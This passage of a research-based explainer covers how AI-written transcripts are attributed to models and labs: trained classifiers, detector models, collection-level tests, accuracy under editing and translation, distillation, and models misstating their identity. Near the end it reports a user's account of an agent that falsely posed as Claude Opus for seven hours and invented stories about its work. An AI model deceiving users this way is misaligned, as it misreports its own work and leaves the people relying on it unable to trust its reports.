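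ATLAS also compares imitations, so a high score for Claude means the text resembles what Qwen learned from Claude Opus 4.6. The training texts were short news articles, encyclopaedia entries, research abstracts and product reviews. A chatbot's reply to an upset user is a different kind of writing, so an investigator would need to test ATLAS on such replies before relying on it for them.

### Asking a model to name the author

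In May 2026, someone accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. The magazine *Granta*, which had published the story, investigated by asking Claude whether AI had written it. According to Desai and colleagues, many people mocked *Granta* as naive, and the author was later cleared. The researchers argue that the magazine was only a few months early, because the strongest models are now good at detecting AI-written text and can often name the lab whose model wrote it.

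The method needs no special training. The detector, the model that judges the text, has no list of candidates and can't search the web or see samples of other models' writing, so it relies on what it learned about those models in its original training. It must list the features it noticed and, for each one, quote a passage, name the model the feature points to, and rate the strength of the evidence. It then weighs the evidence, names the deciding factors, and gives an answer and a confidence level.

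Asking a model for evidence can make its answer more accurate. GPT-6.1 Sol was tested on a separate question, whether a person or an AI had come up with a text's ideas. It was right 85% of the time when given only the question, and about 97% of the time when the prompt included definitions and a structured request for evidence.

The explanations can also be used to describe how each lab's models write, or at least how detectors see them. The researchers had 34 models write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, and four detectors produced 288,430 observations about them. Claude Opus 5.5 grouped observations that described the same habit in different words, so the researchers could count how often each habit came up. They later added a fifth detector, Claude Fable 5.2, using the same groups. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon gave largely similar accounts of the three biggest labs.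 The table lists some of the traits they cited.

| Models | Content and tone | Punctuation and layout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's GPT | Hedged claims; gaps in the evidence pointed out rather than filled with invented details; aphorisms; clipped dialogue in stories | Curly quotation marks; no comma before the last item in a list; one-line paragraphs in stories |
| Anthropic's Claude | Charity towards opposing views; dry wit; quiet endings; accurate real-world detail in opinion pieces | Spaces around dashes; clauses joined by repeated "and" in stories |
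| Google's Gemini | Piled-up adjectives and intensifiers; clichés; invented sources and quotations in news articles; the same common names for invented people | A mixture of curly and straight quotation marks; a place and date at the start of news articles; italics for emphasis in stories |

A reader can check whether a transcript has these traits, which is an advantage over a classifier that returns only a name. But the explanation may not describe what produced the answer. Desai and colleagues found some evidence of this in their work on telling human from AI writing. In 9.5% of its explanations for texts written entirely by people, Claude Opus 5.5 argued that a date showed the text was older than language models. The researchers then changed every year mentioned in 190 texts to 2026. Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on only a handful of them, about as many as when it judged the same unaltered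 texts twice. So the dates made almost no difference to its verdicts, even though it sometimes cited them as evidence.

Some detectors are also bad at recognizing how other models write. GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash named OpenAI or Anthropic for nearly every text, and they found supposed GPT traits more often in other labs' texts than in GPT's own. Their explanations could look as detailed as a better detector's. Anyone who asks a chatbot to identify a transcript should therefore first test it on texts whose authors are known.

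The traits are also easy to lose or copy. A word processor may turn straight quotation marks into curly ones, and a website's house style may add or remove the spaces around dashes. A user can ask any model for dry wit and a quiet ending. Traits that run through a whole text, such as a habit of pointing out missing evidence, are harder to change by accident but need a longer text to show up, so a two-sentence screenshot may not contain any of them.

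### Testing a whole collection

A single answer, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, does little to identify a model because many models may give it. But suppose a chatbot gives that answer 200 times in 1,000 attempts, while the suspected model does so only about 60 times. The difference is far too large to be chance, so the suspected model, used under the same conditions, almost certainly didn't write all of the chatbot's answers.

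*Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (Canonne, Pote and Sarkar, 2025) turns this idea into a general test called Anubis. Given a large set of texts and one suspected model, Anubis decides whether most of the texts came from that model or very few did. It doesn't need examples from other models, but the investigator must be able to generate new texts with the suspected model and find out how likely that model is to produce any given text.

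Anubis groups texts by their probability under the suspected model, because there are too many possible texts to compare directly. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion sequences of just two tokens. Each group, or bucket, covers a range in which the highest probability is twice the lowest, and a last bucket holds texts too improbable for the others. The procedure then has three steps.

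1. The suspected model generates as many new texts as there are in the disputed set, and Anubis puts both sets into buckets.
2. Anubis compares how the two sets are spread across the buckets. Suppose that, from the most probable bucket to the least, three buckets contain 500, 300 and 200 of the suspect's texts, but 200, 300 and 500 of the disputed ones. The first bucket then holds 50% of one set and 20% of the other, and the first two together hold 80% and 50%. The largest gap is 30 percentage points. If the gap is above a set limit, Anubis rejects the suspect.
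3. Two different models could still fill the buckets in the same proportions. Anubis therefore also checks, within each bucket, whether the same individual texts turn up about equally often in both sets.

The last step depends on exact repetition. If a text occurs z times in one set and w times in the other, it adds ((z − w)² − z − w) / (z + w) to the measure of disagreement. A text that occurs once in one set and never in the other therefore adds zero. Short pieces of code often repeat exactly, but long chatbot replies almost never do. For a collection of long conversations, this step would add almost nothing, and the result would depend on the comparison between buckets.

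Canonne and colleagues tested Anubis only on code. They had three small models write 2,000 solutions to each of 164 short programming problems, then mixed solutions from different models to see whether Anubis could identify sets that came mostly from the suspect. It did this well when the difference was large. Given a random pair of sets, one with at least 90% of its solutions from the suspect and one with at most 30%, Anubis ranked them correctly more than 90% of the time. Its performance improved as the number of solutions rose from 500 to 2,000.

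The ability to handle mixed sets is useful because a real collection may include texts that people have edited or that other models wrote. But each set in these tests contained answers to one known problem, so the suspected model could answer the same problem for comparison. Viral posts usually come from many different prompts, most of them unknown. The method can't attribute a single screenshot. It is better suited to a service that an investigator can query repeatedly, or to a large set of answers published with their prompts, as long as the suspected model's probabilities are available.

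## How often is the right model named from a single text?

The best detectors almost always name the right lab when a long English text comes from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. They often fail on other labs' texts, and they hardly ever name the exact version of a recent model. Most of the evidence comes from two late-2026 tests, one by Desai and colleagues and the other by Ko and colleagues. Neither used texts much like the chats, role-play and agent logs that people post online.

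### Long texts and no list of candidates

Desai and colleagues tested writing from 34 models made by 11 labs. Each model was given the same 75 prompts, 25 each for stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Each news prompt gave the topic and length of an article that a real outlet had published in October 2026, and the model wrote its own version. After a few refusals, 2,542 texts remained. Most are far longer than an ordinary chatbot reply, with median lengths of 2,008 words for stories, 1,008 for opinion pieces and 874 for news articles.

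Five current models then judged the texts one at a time.

| Detector | Right lab, texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Right lab, texts by the other eight labs | Right lab, all texts | Right family, all texts | Exact version, all texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 59.9% | 41.0% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 49.7% | 31.6% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 44.8% | 27.9% | 7.1% |
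| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 22.6% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 11.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |

The overall figures depend heavily on which models take part, and here 13 of the 34 writers came from the three biggest labs. The first two columns are more informative. Fable 5.2 made two mistakes on 973 texts from those three labs' models, and Opus 5.5 and Argon were nearly as good. A model that is good at telling human prose from AI prose may still be bad at naming the lab. Sol was about as accurate as Opus 5.5 at the first task but much worse than the other three models at the second.

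Fable 5.2's 35% average for the other eight labs covers a wide range. It named Mistral for 92% of the texts by Mistral Large 3, but xAI for only 5% of those by Grok 4.7. Results also varied sharply between models from the same lab. Fable 5.2 named the Chinese lab Moonshot for 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, but for none of those by Kimi K3, released in July. The three best detectors usually attributed Kimi K3's texts to Claude.

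Errors like these also make the answer "Anthropic" less reliable than one might expect from the near-perfect score on Claude's texts. Fable 5.2 attributed so many other labs' texts to Anthropic and OpenAI that it was right only 51% of the time when it named Anthropic and 39% when it named OpenAI. Both figures would be higher in a collection with fewer texts from the smaller labs.

### Why detectors don't name the newest versions

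Fable 5.2 correctly named the exact version for about 270 texts. All but one of those came from the ten models released in 2024 and 2025, and the other was among 1,792 texts by the 24 models released in 2026. Fable 5.2 did best on the three oldest models, Qwen2.5 72B, Gemma 3 27B and Command A, naming the exact version for 64% of their texts. Opus 5.5 did so for about half of those three models' texts and for none of the texts by the 2026 models.

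The most likely reason is that the detectors were trained on too little text by the newest models. To learn how Claude Opus 5 writes, a detector needs training texts labelled as that model's work, for instance in reviews, forum posts or research datasets. Such texts build up over the months after a release, so training data that ends before the release contains none.

The training cutoff can't be the whole explanation. Fable 5.2's training data runs to June 2026, and eight of the 24 models had come out by the end of April. It still correctly identified the source of at most one of their nearly 600 texts. Desai and colleagues conclude that success depends on how long a model has been public, and a few months don't seem to be enough.

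Successive versions of a model can also write very much alike, which makes them hard to tell apart. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained a simple statistical classifier on answers from pairs of related models. It told Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B apart in only 66% of answers, when guessing would get 50%. It reached 72% for Llama 3.1 70B and the newer Llama 4 Maverick. A stronger classifier might do better, but more samples alone may not be enough to identify a version from one text.

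The same continuity makes it easier to name the lab. Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 95% of GPT-6.1 Sol's texts and 99% of Gemini 4 Argon's, even though both models came out after Opus 5.5.

Because a detector can be better at naming the lab than the exact version, its stated confidence can be low even when it has the lab right. Fable 5.2 gave a confidence below 50% on 771 of the 973 texts by the three biggest labs, but it named the wrong lab for only two of them. It had been told to give one confidence figure for its whole answer, including the exact version. If a chatbot says it is 40% confident that Claude Opus 5 wrote a text, the 40% applies to that exact version and is not an estimate of the chance that the lab is Anthropic.

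### Shorter texts and newer versions

Ko and colleagues tested much shorter texts, of 90 to 220 words, from the five model families that ATLAS chooses among. Their collection, MAABench, contains 228,520 texts by four versions of each family. They trained ATLAS and nine older methods only on news articles, reviews and similar texts by each family's oldest version, and kept the three later versions for testing. For GPT, the later versions were GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra.

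Each method was then tested under four conditions. The first used kinds of text and model versions that were in the training data. The second used the same versions but new kinds of text, patent abstracts and forum questions. The third used the original kinds of text from three later versions, and the fourth used the new kinds of text from those later versions. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

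| Method | Familiar conditions | New kinds of text | New versions | Both new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ATLAS | 99.7% | 98.0% | 84.3% | 74.3% |
| Classifier of Sun and colleagues | 99.6% | 95.0% | 72.0% | 65.3% |
| Sniffer | 76.0% | 64.5% | 52.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-who | 58.6% | 55.3% | 41.7% | 39.9% |

A test under familiar conditions (the first column) can be misleading. ATLAS and the classifier of Sun and colleagues, which Ko and colleagues retrained for this comparison, are almost equally accurate there but 12 percentage points apart on new versions. Three other methods that learn from labelled texts scored over 99% under familiar conditions and 70% to 71% on new versions. Sniffer and GPT-who, which use only a few measurements of each text, were much less accurate even under familiar conditions.

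A viral transcript most closely matches the last condition, since it may come from a recent model and is unlikely to be a news article or a product review. The 74% is an average over the five families. ATLAS still recognised more than 92% of Claude's texts, but it misattributed 52.5% of Gemini's to Claude. Accuracy also tended to fall with each later release.

Retraining could prevent some of this loss, and it may not take much data. With 1,000 training texts per family instead of about 30,000, ATLAS was still right 98.7% of the time under familiar conditions. An investigator who can use a new model on its first day could therefore collect enough samples quickly. Retraining doesn't help with a model the investigator doesn't know about or can't use.

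ATLAS did poorly on new versions of Gemini, whereas Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 recognised nearly every text from Google's latest models. Several differences may explain this. The texts in MAABench are much shorter, and the instructions for writing them ruled out headings, lists and other formatting. ATLAS had also seen only one version of each family, while a detector such as Fable 5.2 has probably seen text by many versions. Nobody has yet published results for both methods on the same texts, so it is unknown how much each difference matters.

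### Length and editing

A post on social media may show only two or three sentences of an answer, but the test by Desai and colleagues had too few short texts to show whether they are harder to attribute. Only 29 of the 973 texts by the three biggest labs had fewer than 500 words. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 named the right lab for all 29, and Argon did for 28. Fable 5.2's only two errors were on texts of 521 and 525 words, near the short end of the collection.

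Modarres and colleagues asked eight models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 799 open-ended questions. They disguised the answers heavily by having another model paraphrase them and then removing the formatting, capitals and punctuation. Given 50 words from the beginning or middle of a disguised answer, their classifier picked the right model about 22% of the time. It was right about 27% of the time with 50 words from the end and about 50% with the full answer, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Accuracy was higher on less altered text, where it also rose with length.

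The ending of a response was more useful than the opening for identifying the model in this test, although the first words were quite informative in the tests by Sun and colleagues. Here, the researchers had cropped both ends of each answer, which removed many of the stock openings, and the paraphrase had probably changed others.

They also measured how much each kind of disguise matters on full answers.

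| What the classifier received | Correct answers, eight models |
| --- | --- |
| The original answer | 81.4% |
| The answer with both ends cropped and no formatting, capitals or punctuation | 67.0% |
| The answer with about a third of its sentences paraphrased | 77.9% |
| A full paraphrase | 71.9% |
| A full paraphrase, then cropped and stripped in the same way | 55.9% |

Each change removes some evidence, but the classifier still scores well above chance even under the heaviest disguise. The original score of 81% can't be compared directly with the 97% that Sun and colleagues reported, because they had fewer candidate models, far more training answers and a much more powerful classifier.

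Mixing in human writing lowers accuracy more. Ko and colleagues also ran ATLAS on OpenTuringBench, which covers seven open-weight models. When a model had rewritten one of its own articles, ATLAS still named the right model 98.8% of the time. When a model had revised and continued a text by a person, accuracy fell to 41.9%. The best older method reached 32.4% on those texts, and guessing would get about 14%. A student who asks a chatbot to polish and finish her essay produces this kind of text, which may contain many of her own sentences.

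Viral transcripts more often involve the opposite case, in which a person trims a model's answer, corrects a word or makes a line more shocking. None of these three studies tested this. Modarres and colleagues say that their automatic changes can't represent everything people do to a text. Altering a few words in a long answer would probably make little difference to the attribution, so a correct attribution would not reveal the edits.

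### What the user asked for

How often a classifier identifies the right model can depend more on the task than on whether the text was disguised. Modarres and colleagues trained their classifier on three sets of prompts and tested it on a fourth set, which covered five tasks.

| Task | Correct answers, eight models |
| --- | --- |
| Argument or advice | 95.3% |
| Creative writing | 87.8% |
| Explanation | 84.7% |
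| Combining supplied sources | 39.4% |
| Rewriting a supplied text | 35.9% |

A model has fewer choices in which to show its habits when it rewrites a user's paragraph, because much of the content and many of the words are already fixed. When it gives advice about leaving a job, it must choose the points, their order and the tone. Many alarming or flattering transcripts consist of advice or conversation, which is much easier to attribute than a summary or a reworded email. Each task had only 40 prompts, or 320 answers from the eight models, but the small sample can't explain so large a gap between tasks.

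The effect of personas is harder to assess. ATLAS scored 98% on new kinds of text in a test that also changed the system prompt, telling the model to write as "a patent specialist" or "a member of an online Q&A community". This shows that a mild professional role doesn't hide the model's family. But the prompt still asked for continuous prose of the same length, and writing a patent abstract as a patent specialist requires little role-play. Users who spend hours in role-play may dictate how a character speaks, ban certain phrases and correct the model whenever it returns to its usual style. Neither Ko and colleagues nor Desai and colleagues tested anything like this. The good results on fiction suggest that some habits would survive, but in those tests the model was free to choose the voice.

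Programmers who use an API can often change the temperature, which can make a classifier less accurate even when the model and the subject stay the same. On OpenTuringBench, the ATLAS classifier's score fell from 99.8% to 89.7% when the test articles came from the same models at higher temperatures.

### Other languages

Desai and colleagues had the same 34 models write opinion pieces in Bulgarian, French, Hindi, Japanese, Polish, Russian and Spanish, with only five prompts per language. Opus 5.5 was the only judge, and its results were close to those for English. It named the right lab for 98.2% of the pieces by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, compared with 99.1% in English. For the other eight labs, it was right 15.8% of the time, compared with 18.1% in English. Its accuracy for those eight labs was lowest in Hindi, at 7.6%, although it named the right lab for every Hindi piece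 from the other three.

A classifier trained on only one language does much worse in another. Modarres and colleagues trained theirs on English answers and tested it on answers that the same eight models had written in Chinese and Persian. It was right 39% of the time for Chinese and 35% for Persian. After training on Persian, it was right for only 20% of English answers, not far above the 12.5% expected from guessing. When they trained and tested in the same language, the results for Chinese and Persian followed the same broad pattern as those for English. Opus 5.5 was presumably trained on a great deal of text in all seven languages it judged, so it doesn't have the same drop in accuracy between languages.

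*MultiGhostBench* (2026) is a benchmark for attributing long texts in several languages, and La Cava and colleagues have studied attribution in 18. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review for people who analyse language as legal evidence, welcomes the 18-language study but recommends interpreting results cautiously and using models that practitioners have validated locally. An investigator with a transcript in Tagalog, for example, would first need to test the method on Tagalog texts of known origin.

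All of these results are for text in the language the model wrote it in. A post may instead contain an English translation of a Japanese conversation, and the translator, often another AI model, chose every word of it. Sun and colleagues' good result with Chinese translations is little help here, because an investigator who doesn't know which translator produced a post can't train a classifier on that translator's work.

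### Screenshots, conversations and agent logs

None of these three studies tested text taken from a picture. Text-recognition software may misread punctuation or join separate paragraphs, which removes some of the clues that detectors use. Removing the formatting, capitals, punctuation, and the start and end of the answer lowered the accuracy of Modarres and colleagues' classifier by about 14 percentage points. Recognition errors would usually remove fewer of these clues, but they can also change words. Cropping is probably a bigger problem, since a screenshot often shows only part of an answer.

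Real conversations also have many turns, but Desai et al. and Ko et al. tested only texts written in response to a single request. In a long chat, a model may pick up the user's vocabulary and tone, which would make its usual style harder to recognize. But twenty short replies also contain more evidence than one, and it is hard to tell which effect is larger without a test.

Agent logs differ even more from the stories and articles in these tests. Much of a log consists of web pages, files and error messages that the agent read but did not write, so an investigator would first have to separate out the model's own output. That may be only a few short notes, some commands and a lot of code, and the task dictates much of what the commands and code must contain. Desai and colleagues cite earlier work, including a study of code, in which models relied on superficial cues to attribute texts and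 failed once the researchers controlled for those cues.

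## Why is one model mistaken for another?

One model's writing can look like another's because its developer trained it on the other model's answers, or because the prose of current AI models has grown more alike. People also misidentify a model when they ask it for its name and believe the answer.

### How a student model picks up its teacher's style

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). In its simplest form it works like this.

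1. The developer sends the teacher a large number of prompts and saves the answers.
2. The student receives a prompt and the beginning of the teacher's answer, and computes a probability for every possible next token.
3. The training software adjusts the student's weights so that the token the teacher actually wrote becomes more probable. It then moves on to the next token.

The training tries to make this quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

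loss = − the sum, over every token in the answer, of log p(token | prompt, earlier tokens)

where p is the student's probability. The formula treats every token alike, whether it carries information or is only a mannerism. Suppose the teacher starts an answer about income tax with "Honestly" and the student gave that word a probability of 0.01. The word adds 4.6 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.5, it adds only 0.7. The student would gain exactly as much from learning a tax rate to which it had given the same low probability. But a particular tax rate may come up in one answer out of 100,000, while the teacher's favourite openings and sentence rhythms come up in nearly all of them, so the training pushes the student towards them again and again. Gudibande and colleagues, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), found that models trained on ChatGPT's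 answers copied its style well but gained little of its factual accuracy.

Ko and colleagues tested whether the inherited style is strong enough to reveal the teacher. They collected about 2,000 short texts from each of six public models whose makers name the model they distilled. Two were distilled from GPT, two from Claude and two from Gemini. The researchers then trained a version of ATLAS with only those three families as candidates. For each text, they measured how much better each family's adapter predicted it than plain Qwen did, and compared that improvement with the adapter's usual improvement on texts by Mistral and Llama. This prevents an adapter from scoring highest just because it predicts all AI text well.

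For each of the six students, ATLAS picked the true teacher most often, which guessing would achieve about once in 729 tries. The share of texts that it attributed to the true teacher ranged from 63% to 94%. Two of the students started from the same base model, Qwen3-8B, so any difference between them must come from what their makers trained them on afterwards. ATLAS attributed 94% of the texts to GPT when the student had learned from GPT, but only 31% when it had learned from Gemini.

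### New models that read like Claude or GPT

Companies seldom announce that they have distilled a competitor's model, so for most commercial models an investigator can only infer distillation from the prose. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude.

Fable 5.2's mistakes are the most informative because it could recognise text from Moonshot's earlier models. It recognised nearly all the texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by Kimi K2.6, the last release before Kimi K3, but none by Kimi K3. Similarly, among Alibaba's models, it recognised at least 80% of the texts by each of three older Qwen models but almost none by the two Qwen3.8 models. It attributed most of the Qwen3.8 texts to GPT. The same comparison isn't possible for Zhipu's GLM models because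 Fable 5.2 had never been good at recognising them.

Detectors sometimes name a famous lab when they don't recognise a text. This could explain why Fable 5.2 mistook Kimi K3 for Claude, since Kimi K3 came out after Fable 5.2's training data ends. Opus 5.5 and Argon also attributed about 90% of the texts by Kimi K2, a 2025 model, to Claude, but they found far fewer of Claude's typical traits in them than in Kimi K3's. In the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, all three detectors noticed the dry wit that they associate with Claude. Opus 5.5 also noted endings that return to the opening, and Argon noted spaces around dashes.

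Desai and colleagues checked the resemblance with a method that doesn't depend on a detector's opinion. Burrows' Delta, a standard measure in the study of literary authorship, compares how often writers use common words. The researchers counted the 150 most common words and added 16 features of punctuation, sentences and layout. They expressed each count as a number of standard deviations above or below the average, written z. The distance between writers A and B is then the average gap:

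Δ(A, B) = (1/166) × the sum, over all 166 features, of | z(A) − z(B) |

If one model's use of "and" is 1.0 standard deviations above average and another's is 0.7 above, for example, that word adds 0.3 to the sum. A distance of zero would mean that both models use the words equally often, but word use varies even among one model's texts. When the researchers split a model's texts at random into two halves, the halves were about 0.2 apart.

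Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8 Max and the newest MiniMax models were 0.21 to 0.24 away from the nearest Claude or GPT model, while earlier releases from the same four labs were at least 0.27 away. By this measure, Kimi K3 is nearly as close to a Claude model as a model is to itself. Among models from outside the three biggest labs, the closer a model was to Claude relative to GPT, the more often detectors mistook it for Claude, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Most of the detectors' mistakes therefore reflect a real similarity in the writing.

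Good evidence that a transcript from late 2026 has Claude's style narrows the source to Claude or another model that writes like it. Anyone with enough hardware can privately run an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3.

### Two methods, two answers about Kimi K2.6

Ko and colleagues also ran their three-family version of ATLAS on commercial models with no publicly confirmed teacher. The table gives the percentage of each model's texts that ATLAS attributed to each family.

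| Model | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41.5 | 27.8 | 30.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.6 | 9.3 | 0.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 31.5 | 63.6 | 4.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.2 | 84.7 | 0.1 |
| MiniMax M2.7 Turbo | 6.2 | 93.8 | 0.0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 56.4 | 43.6 | 0.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 14.8 | 85.2 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.2 | 7.8 | 0.1 |

Much of this agrees with the results from Desai and colleagues. Their detectors also took most of Grok 4.7's texts for GPT's, and they attributed MiniMax M2.5 mostly to Claude but the later M3 to GPT. The two studies seem to contradict each other on Kimi K2.6, though, since ATLAS calls it Claude-like and Fable 5.2 usually attributed its texts to Moonshot.

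The answers differ because Fable 5.2 could name any lab it knew, while ATLAS, a closed-set method, had to choose GPT, Claude or Gemini. Kimi K2.6 can be closer to Claude than to GPT or Gemini and still have its own style. Opus 5.5 and Argon, which were worse at recognising Kimi models in general, named Moonshot for only 29% and 8% of Kimi K2.6's texts. A detector that hasn't learned a lab's style is limited in much the same way as ATLAS, even when it is allowed to name any lab.

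The short list also makes the table weak evidence of distillation, because every model has to be closest to one of three families. ATLAS found that four Korean open-weight models were all closest to GPT, with 59% to 73% of each model's texts matched to it, although Ko and colleagues had no established teacher for any of them. As a safeguard, the researchers counted the texts that none of the three adapters predicted better than plain Qwen. These made up 68% of the texts from Falcon3 and 75% from Granite 3.0, two models with no reported distillation from these families, but at most 1.5% for every commercial or Korean model. However, Falcon3 and Granite 3.0 are small models from 2024, and they may differ from the others because of their age and size, not because their developers avoided distillation. A better control would be a large 2026 model whose developer had kept other models' writing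 out of its training data, but such a model may not exist.

### Accusations of distillation, and what style can add

Public accusations of distillation rest partly on evidence other than style, since an AI company can see which accounts send it requests. In July 2026, six days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House technology official Michael Kratsios accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

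Two months later, in a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests, using proxy services to get around geographic restrictions. The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique but objected to its use here to copy restricted capabilities in breach of the American companies' terms.

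Anthropic also alleges, in Desai and colleagues' summary, that Moonshot ran a campaign against Claude between May and July 2026 and that Zhipu ran one for 17 days in June and July. Kimi K3 came out in July and GLM-5.3 in August, so the alleged dates fit the change in style. Still, Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and the agencies belong to a government that treats Chinese AI as a strategic rival. The claim about Grok, by contrast, comes from the company's own side. Elon Musk testified in court that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. That makes distillation a likely reason for Grok 4.7's resemblance to GPT, although it doesn't show what went into that version.

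A resemblance alone can't prove that a developer distilled Claude or GPT directly. The web contains a lot of text by both models, so a developer who trains on web pages will include some of it without sending either model a request. A developer may also have distilled a third model that had learned from Claude. Models from two labs could also develop similar habits independently if the labs reward the same qualities. Burrows' Delta gives the same distance in both directions, so working out which model learned from the other requires their release dates.

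A lack of resemblance doesn't prove that a lab didn't distill another lab's model, either. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba distilled Claude into Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.7, but Fable 5.2 correctly named Alibaba for 89% of the texts by Qwen3.6 27B. Perhaps Alibaba didn't use Claude's outputs for that model, or perhaps it used them to teach programming, which might leave the model's essays and stories unchanged. The next Qwen generation resembles GPT instead. The US agencies also accuse Alibaba of distilling GPT-5, but an accusation that covers several possible teachers would fit almost any resemblance.

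### If AI prose is converging, why can detectors still name the lab?

Several studies have found that models from different companies write more and more alike. Jiang and colleagues, in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. In nearly all of the 1,250 answers, time was a river or, less often, a weaver. Clark and colleagues (2026), cited by Desai and colleagues, found that recent models from several labs share a dense style that saves tokens but is harder for people to read.

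These findings are compatible with Fable 5.2's near-perfect record on texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, because models can be very similar on average and still differ in small ways that add up over a long text. Suppose two models write identically except when they choose between equivalent wordings, such as "while" and "whereas". One picks the first wording 60% of the time and the other picks it 40% of the time. A single choice is weak evidence of which model wrote the text. But if a text contains 100 independent choices like this, checking which wording is more common will identify the model about 97% of the time.

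Studies of convergence also mostly measure content. Two models can both choose a river metaphor but punctuate the sentence differently. A shared preference for certain ideas makes AI text easier to tell from human text, but it doesn't remove the habits that separate one lab's models from another's. Desai and colleagues found that every Claude, GPT and Gemini model they measured was closest to another model from its own lab, whether it was writing stories, news or opinion pieces.

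Convergence could still explain why Kimi K3 drifted towards Claude, if it did so only because both adopted the same dense style. The researchers tested this by measuring six signs of density, such as strings of three or more nouns and long gaps between grammatically linked words. They estimated how much of each stylistic feature they could predict from these signs, subtracted that part, and recalculated the distances. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were still closest to a Claude model. But Kimi K3's shift towards Claude was only 48% as large as before, and GLM-5.3's was 71% as large, whereas the shifts of the Qwen and MiniMax models towards GPT hardly changed. About half of Kimi K3's apparent shift towards Claude may therefore reflect a dense style shared by models from many labs.

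### "Which model are you?"

Asking a language model what it is can give a wrong answer, because the model has no internal label to look up. It answers a question about its name as it answers any other, by producing probable words, and the probabilities depend on its training and on the text it has been given.

Three kinds of text most affect the name a model gives for itself. During the later stages of training, developers usually include examples in which the model gives its proper name and maker. The training data also contains many web pages on which other chatbots introduce themselves, and since ChatGPT became famous, a large share of those introductions have been ChatGPT's. Finally, the system prompt may state a name. A model told "You are Nova, an assistant made by Acme" at the start of a conversation will usually call itself Nova, whichever company built it, and a dishonest reseller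 can insert "Claude" in the same way.

A model's claim about its exact version is especially unreliable. A company may collect most of the training data before choosing the model's name, so the data contains far more about the model's predecessors than about the model itself. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024), which introduced the term "identity confusion" for such mistakes, records that GPT-4 identified itself as GPT-3 when people used it through the API, and that Google's Gemini-Pro identified itself as Baidu's Wenxin when someone asked in Chinese. Chinese web pages probably contained more introductions by Wenxin than by Gemini.

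The best-known case followed in December 2024, when users noticed that the newly released DeepSeek V3 often called itself ChatGPT. In one test that a researcher posted on X, it did so in five of eight answers. These answers were poor evidence that DeepSeek had trained V3 on ChatGPT's outputs, as many people concluded, because text copied from ordinary web pages could have had the same effect. When iFlytek's Spark model appeared to name OpenAI as its developer, the explanation was that models trained on the same widely used material often give similar answers. The US agencies now make an accusation against DeepSeek similar to the one many people made in 2024, alleging that it distilled American models to train V3.

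Models still often misidentify themselves. *Just Ask* (2026) tested 41 models, and 11 named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) questioned 16 models indirectly, for example by hiding the question in a story, and pressed them with up to three follow-up questions. Individual models plainly gave a false identity in 0% to 82% of their conversations. A direct question would probably produce fewer errors, because developers train their models to answer it.

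The rates can also change sharply from one version to the next. Kimi K2.5 gave a false identity in 61% of its conversations and Kimi K2.6 in 11%. Qwen3.5-Plus did so in 74% and Qwen3.6-Plus in 14%. Krishna and Jain suggest that the newer versions had more training about their own identity, though they haven't confirmed it.

A model can give the wrong name even when its style is distinctive. Kimi K2.5 often gave a false identity, yet Fable 5.2 recognised Moonshot's style in nearly all its texts. Kimi K2.6 made far fewer false claims about its identity, but its style was slightly harder to recognise. A developer can correct the name a model gives with a modest number of training examples and leave the rest of its writing unchanged, so neither the stated name nor the style is a reliable check on the other.

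An AI agent can also give a false name during a long task. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list a user's report on X from early 2026 about an agent that ran on a Kimi model. The user had asked it to start a second agent using Claude Opus. According to the report, the attempt failed, and the Kimi agent posed as Opus for seven hours, making up stories about what Opus was doing, before it admitted that Opus had never been there. The researchers used an AI classifier to screen such reports for plausibility, but they accept that some of those they kept may be false or exaggerated.

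If the report is accurate, a screenshot from any point in those seven hours would have shown an agent called Opus, though Kimi was writing all of its text. Shaffer Shane and colleagues class the incident as strategic deception. A simpler explanation is also possible. A model bases each new sentence on the text so far, so once the conversation contained the false statement that Opus was running, replies in the voice of Opus became the most probable continuation. The later admission is also generated text, and it may only reflect a suspicious user's question. The software's record of which models it called would be better evidence than anything the agent wrote about itself.

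## Can a transcript be checked by running the model again?

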